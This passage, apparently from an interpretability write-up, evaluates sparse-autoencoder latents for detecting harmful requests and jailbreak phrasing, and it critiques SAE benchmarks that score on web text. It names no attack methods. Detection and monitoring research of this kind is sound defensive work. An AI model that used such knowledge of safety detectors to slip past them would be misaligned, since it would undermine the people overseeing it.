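The adapted SAE had 8% more safety latents on the first pool and 11% more on the second. On TRIDENT-Edge, 11,776 of its safety latents were not in Llama Scope's set, which means that about 7,400 of Llama Scope's were not in the adapted SAE's set. Some of the new latents fire on stock phrasing common in attempts to get around safety training. Models trained on the examples the adapted SAE selected also gave unsafe answers to such attempts less often.

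The result agrees with Smith and colleagues', but the counts should be read with caution. On TRIDENT-Edge, the adapted SAE's safety latents make up 45% of its dictionary, so the definition of a safety latent must be very broad. When a language model instead judged Llama Scope's latents by their written explanations, only 8,718 of those it accepted fired on TRIDENT-Edge. Prompts from the evaluation benchmarks also made up 2.9% of the safety documents in the adaptation text. Half of that text was safety material, so the study tests targeted adaptation more than ordinary chat data.

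### Choosing the text for the test

The dependence on test text that made Smith and colleagues' interpretability scores hard to interpret affects any comparison between web-text and chat dictionaries.

*SAEBench*, the standard benchmark, bases its interpretability score on when each latent fires on web text. A language model explains the latent from passages that activate it, and another uses the explanation to pick out the activating passages from a set of 14, ten of them chosen at random. The invented harmful-request concept occurs on 5 in 100 million web tokens, so in a sample of 10 million, its latent would fire correctly less than once on average. Any explanation would be based mostly on misfires, and the latent could score poorly even though it detects harmful requests. The same number of chat tokens would provide about 5,000 correct examples.

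Weighting the scores by frequency doesn't remove the problem, because a chat-specific latent would have almost no weight on web pages. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs on conversations, but the evaluations in their technical paper use text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution unless they say otherwise. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

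Reconstruction scores can't replace a test on the task itself. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 2025 probing study, warns that lower reconstruction error may not mean better results in practice. In the masking experiment, for example, masking lowered explained variance for Pythia at an L0 of 20 from 72.2% to 71.3% but raised sparse probing accuracy from 73.5% to 75.6%.

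Someone choosing a dictionary to detect harmful requests should therefore score its latents on real conversations in the model's chat template. They should also test the detector on kinds of request that were absent from its training data, because tests on familiar prompts barely showed what Gemma Scope's SAEs had lost. The comparison should include a dense probe trained on the same examples, which takes little compute and may already be good enough.
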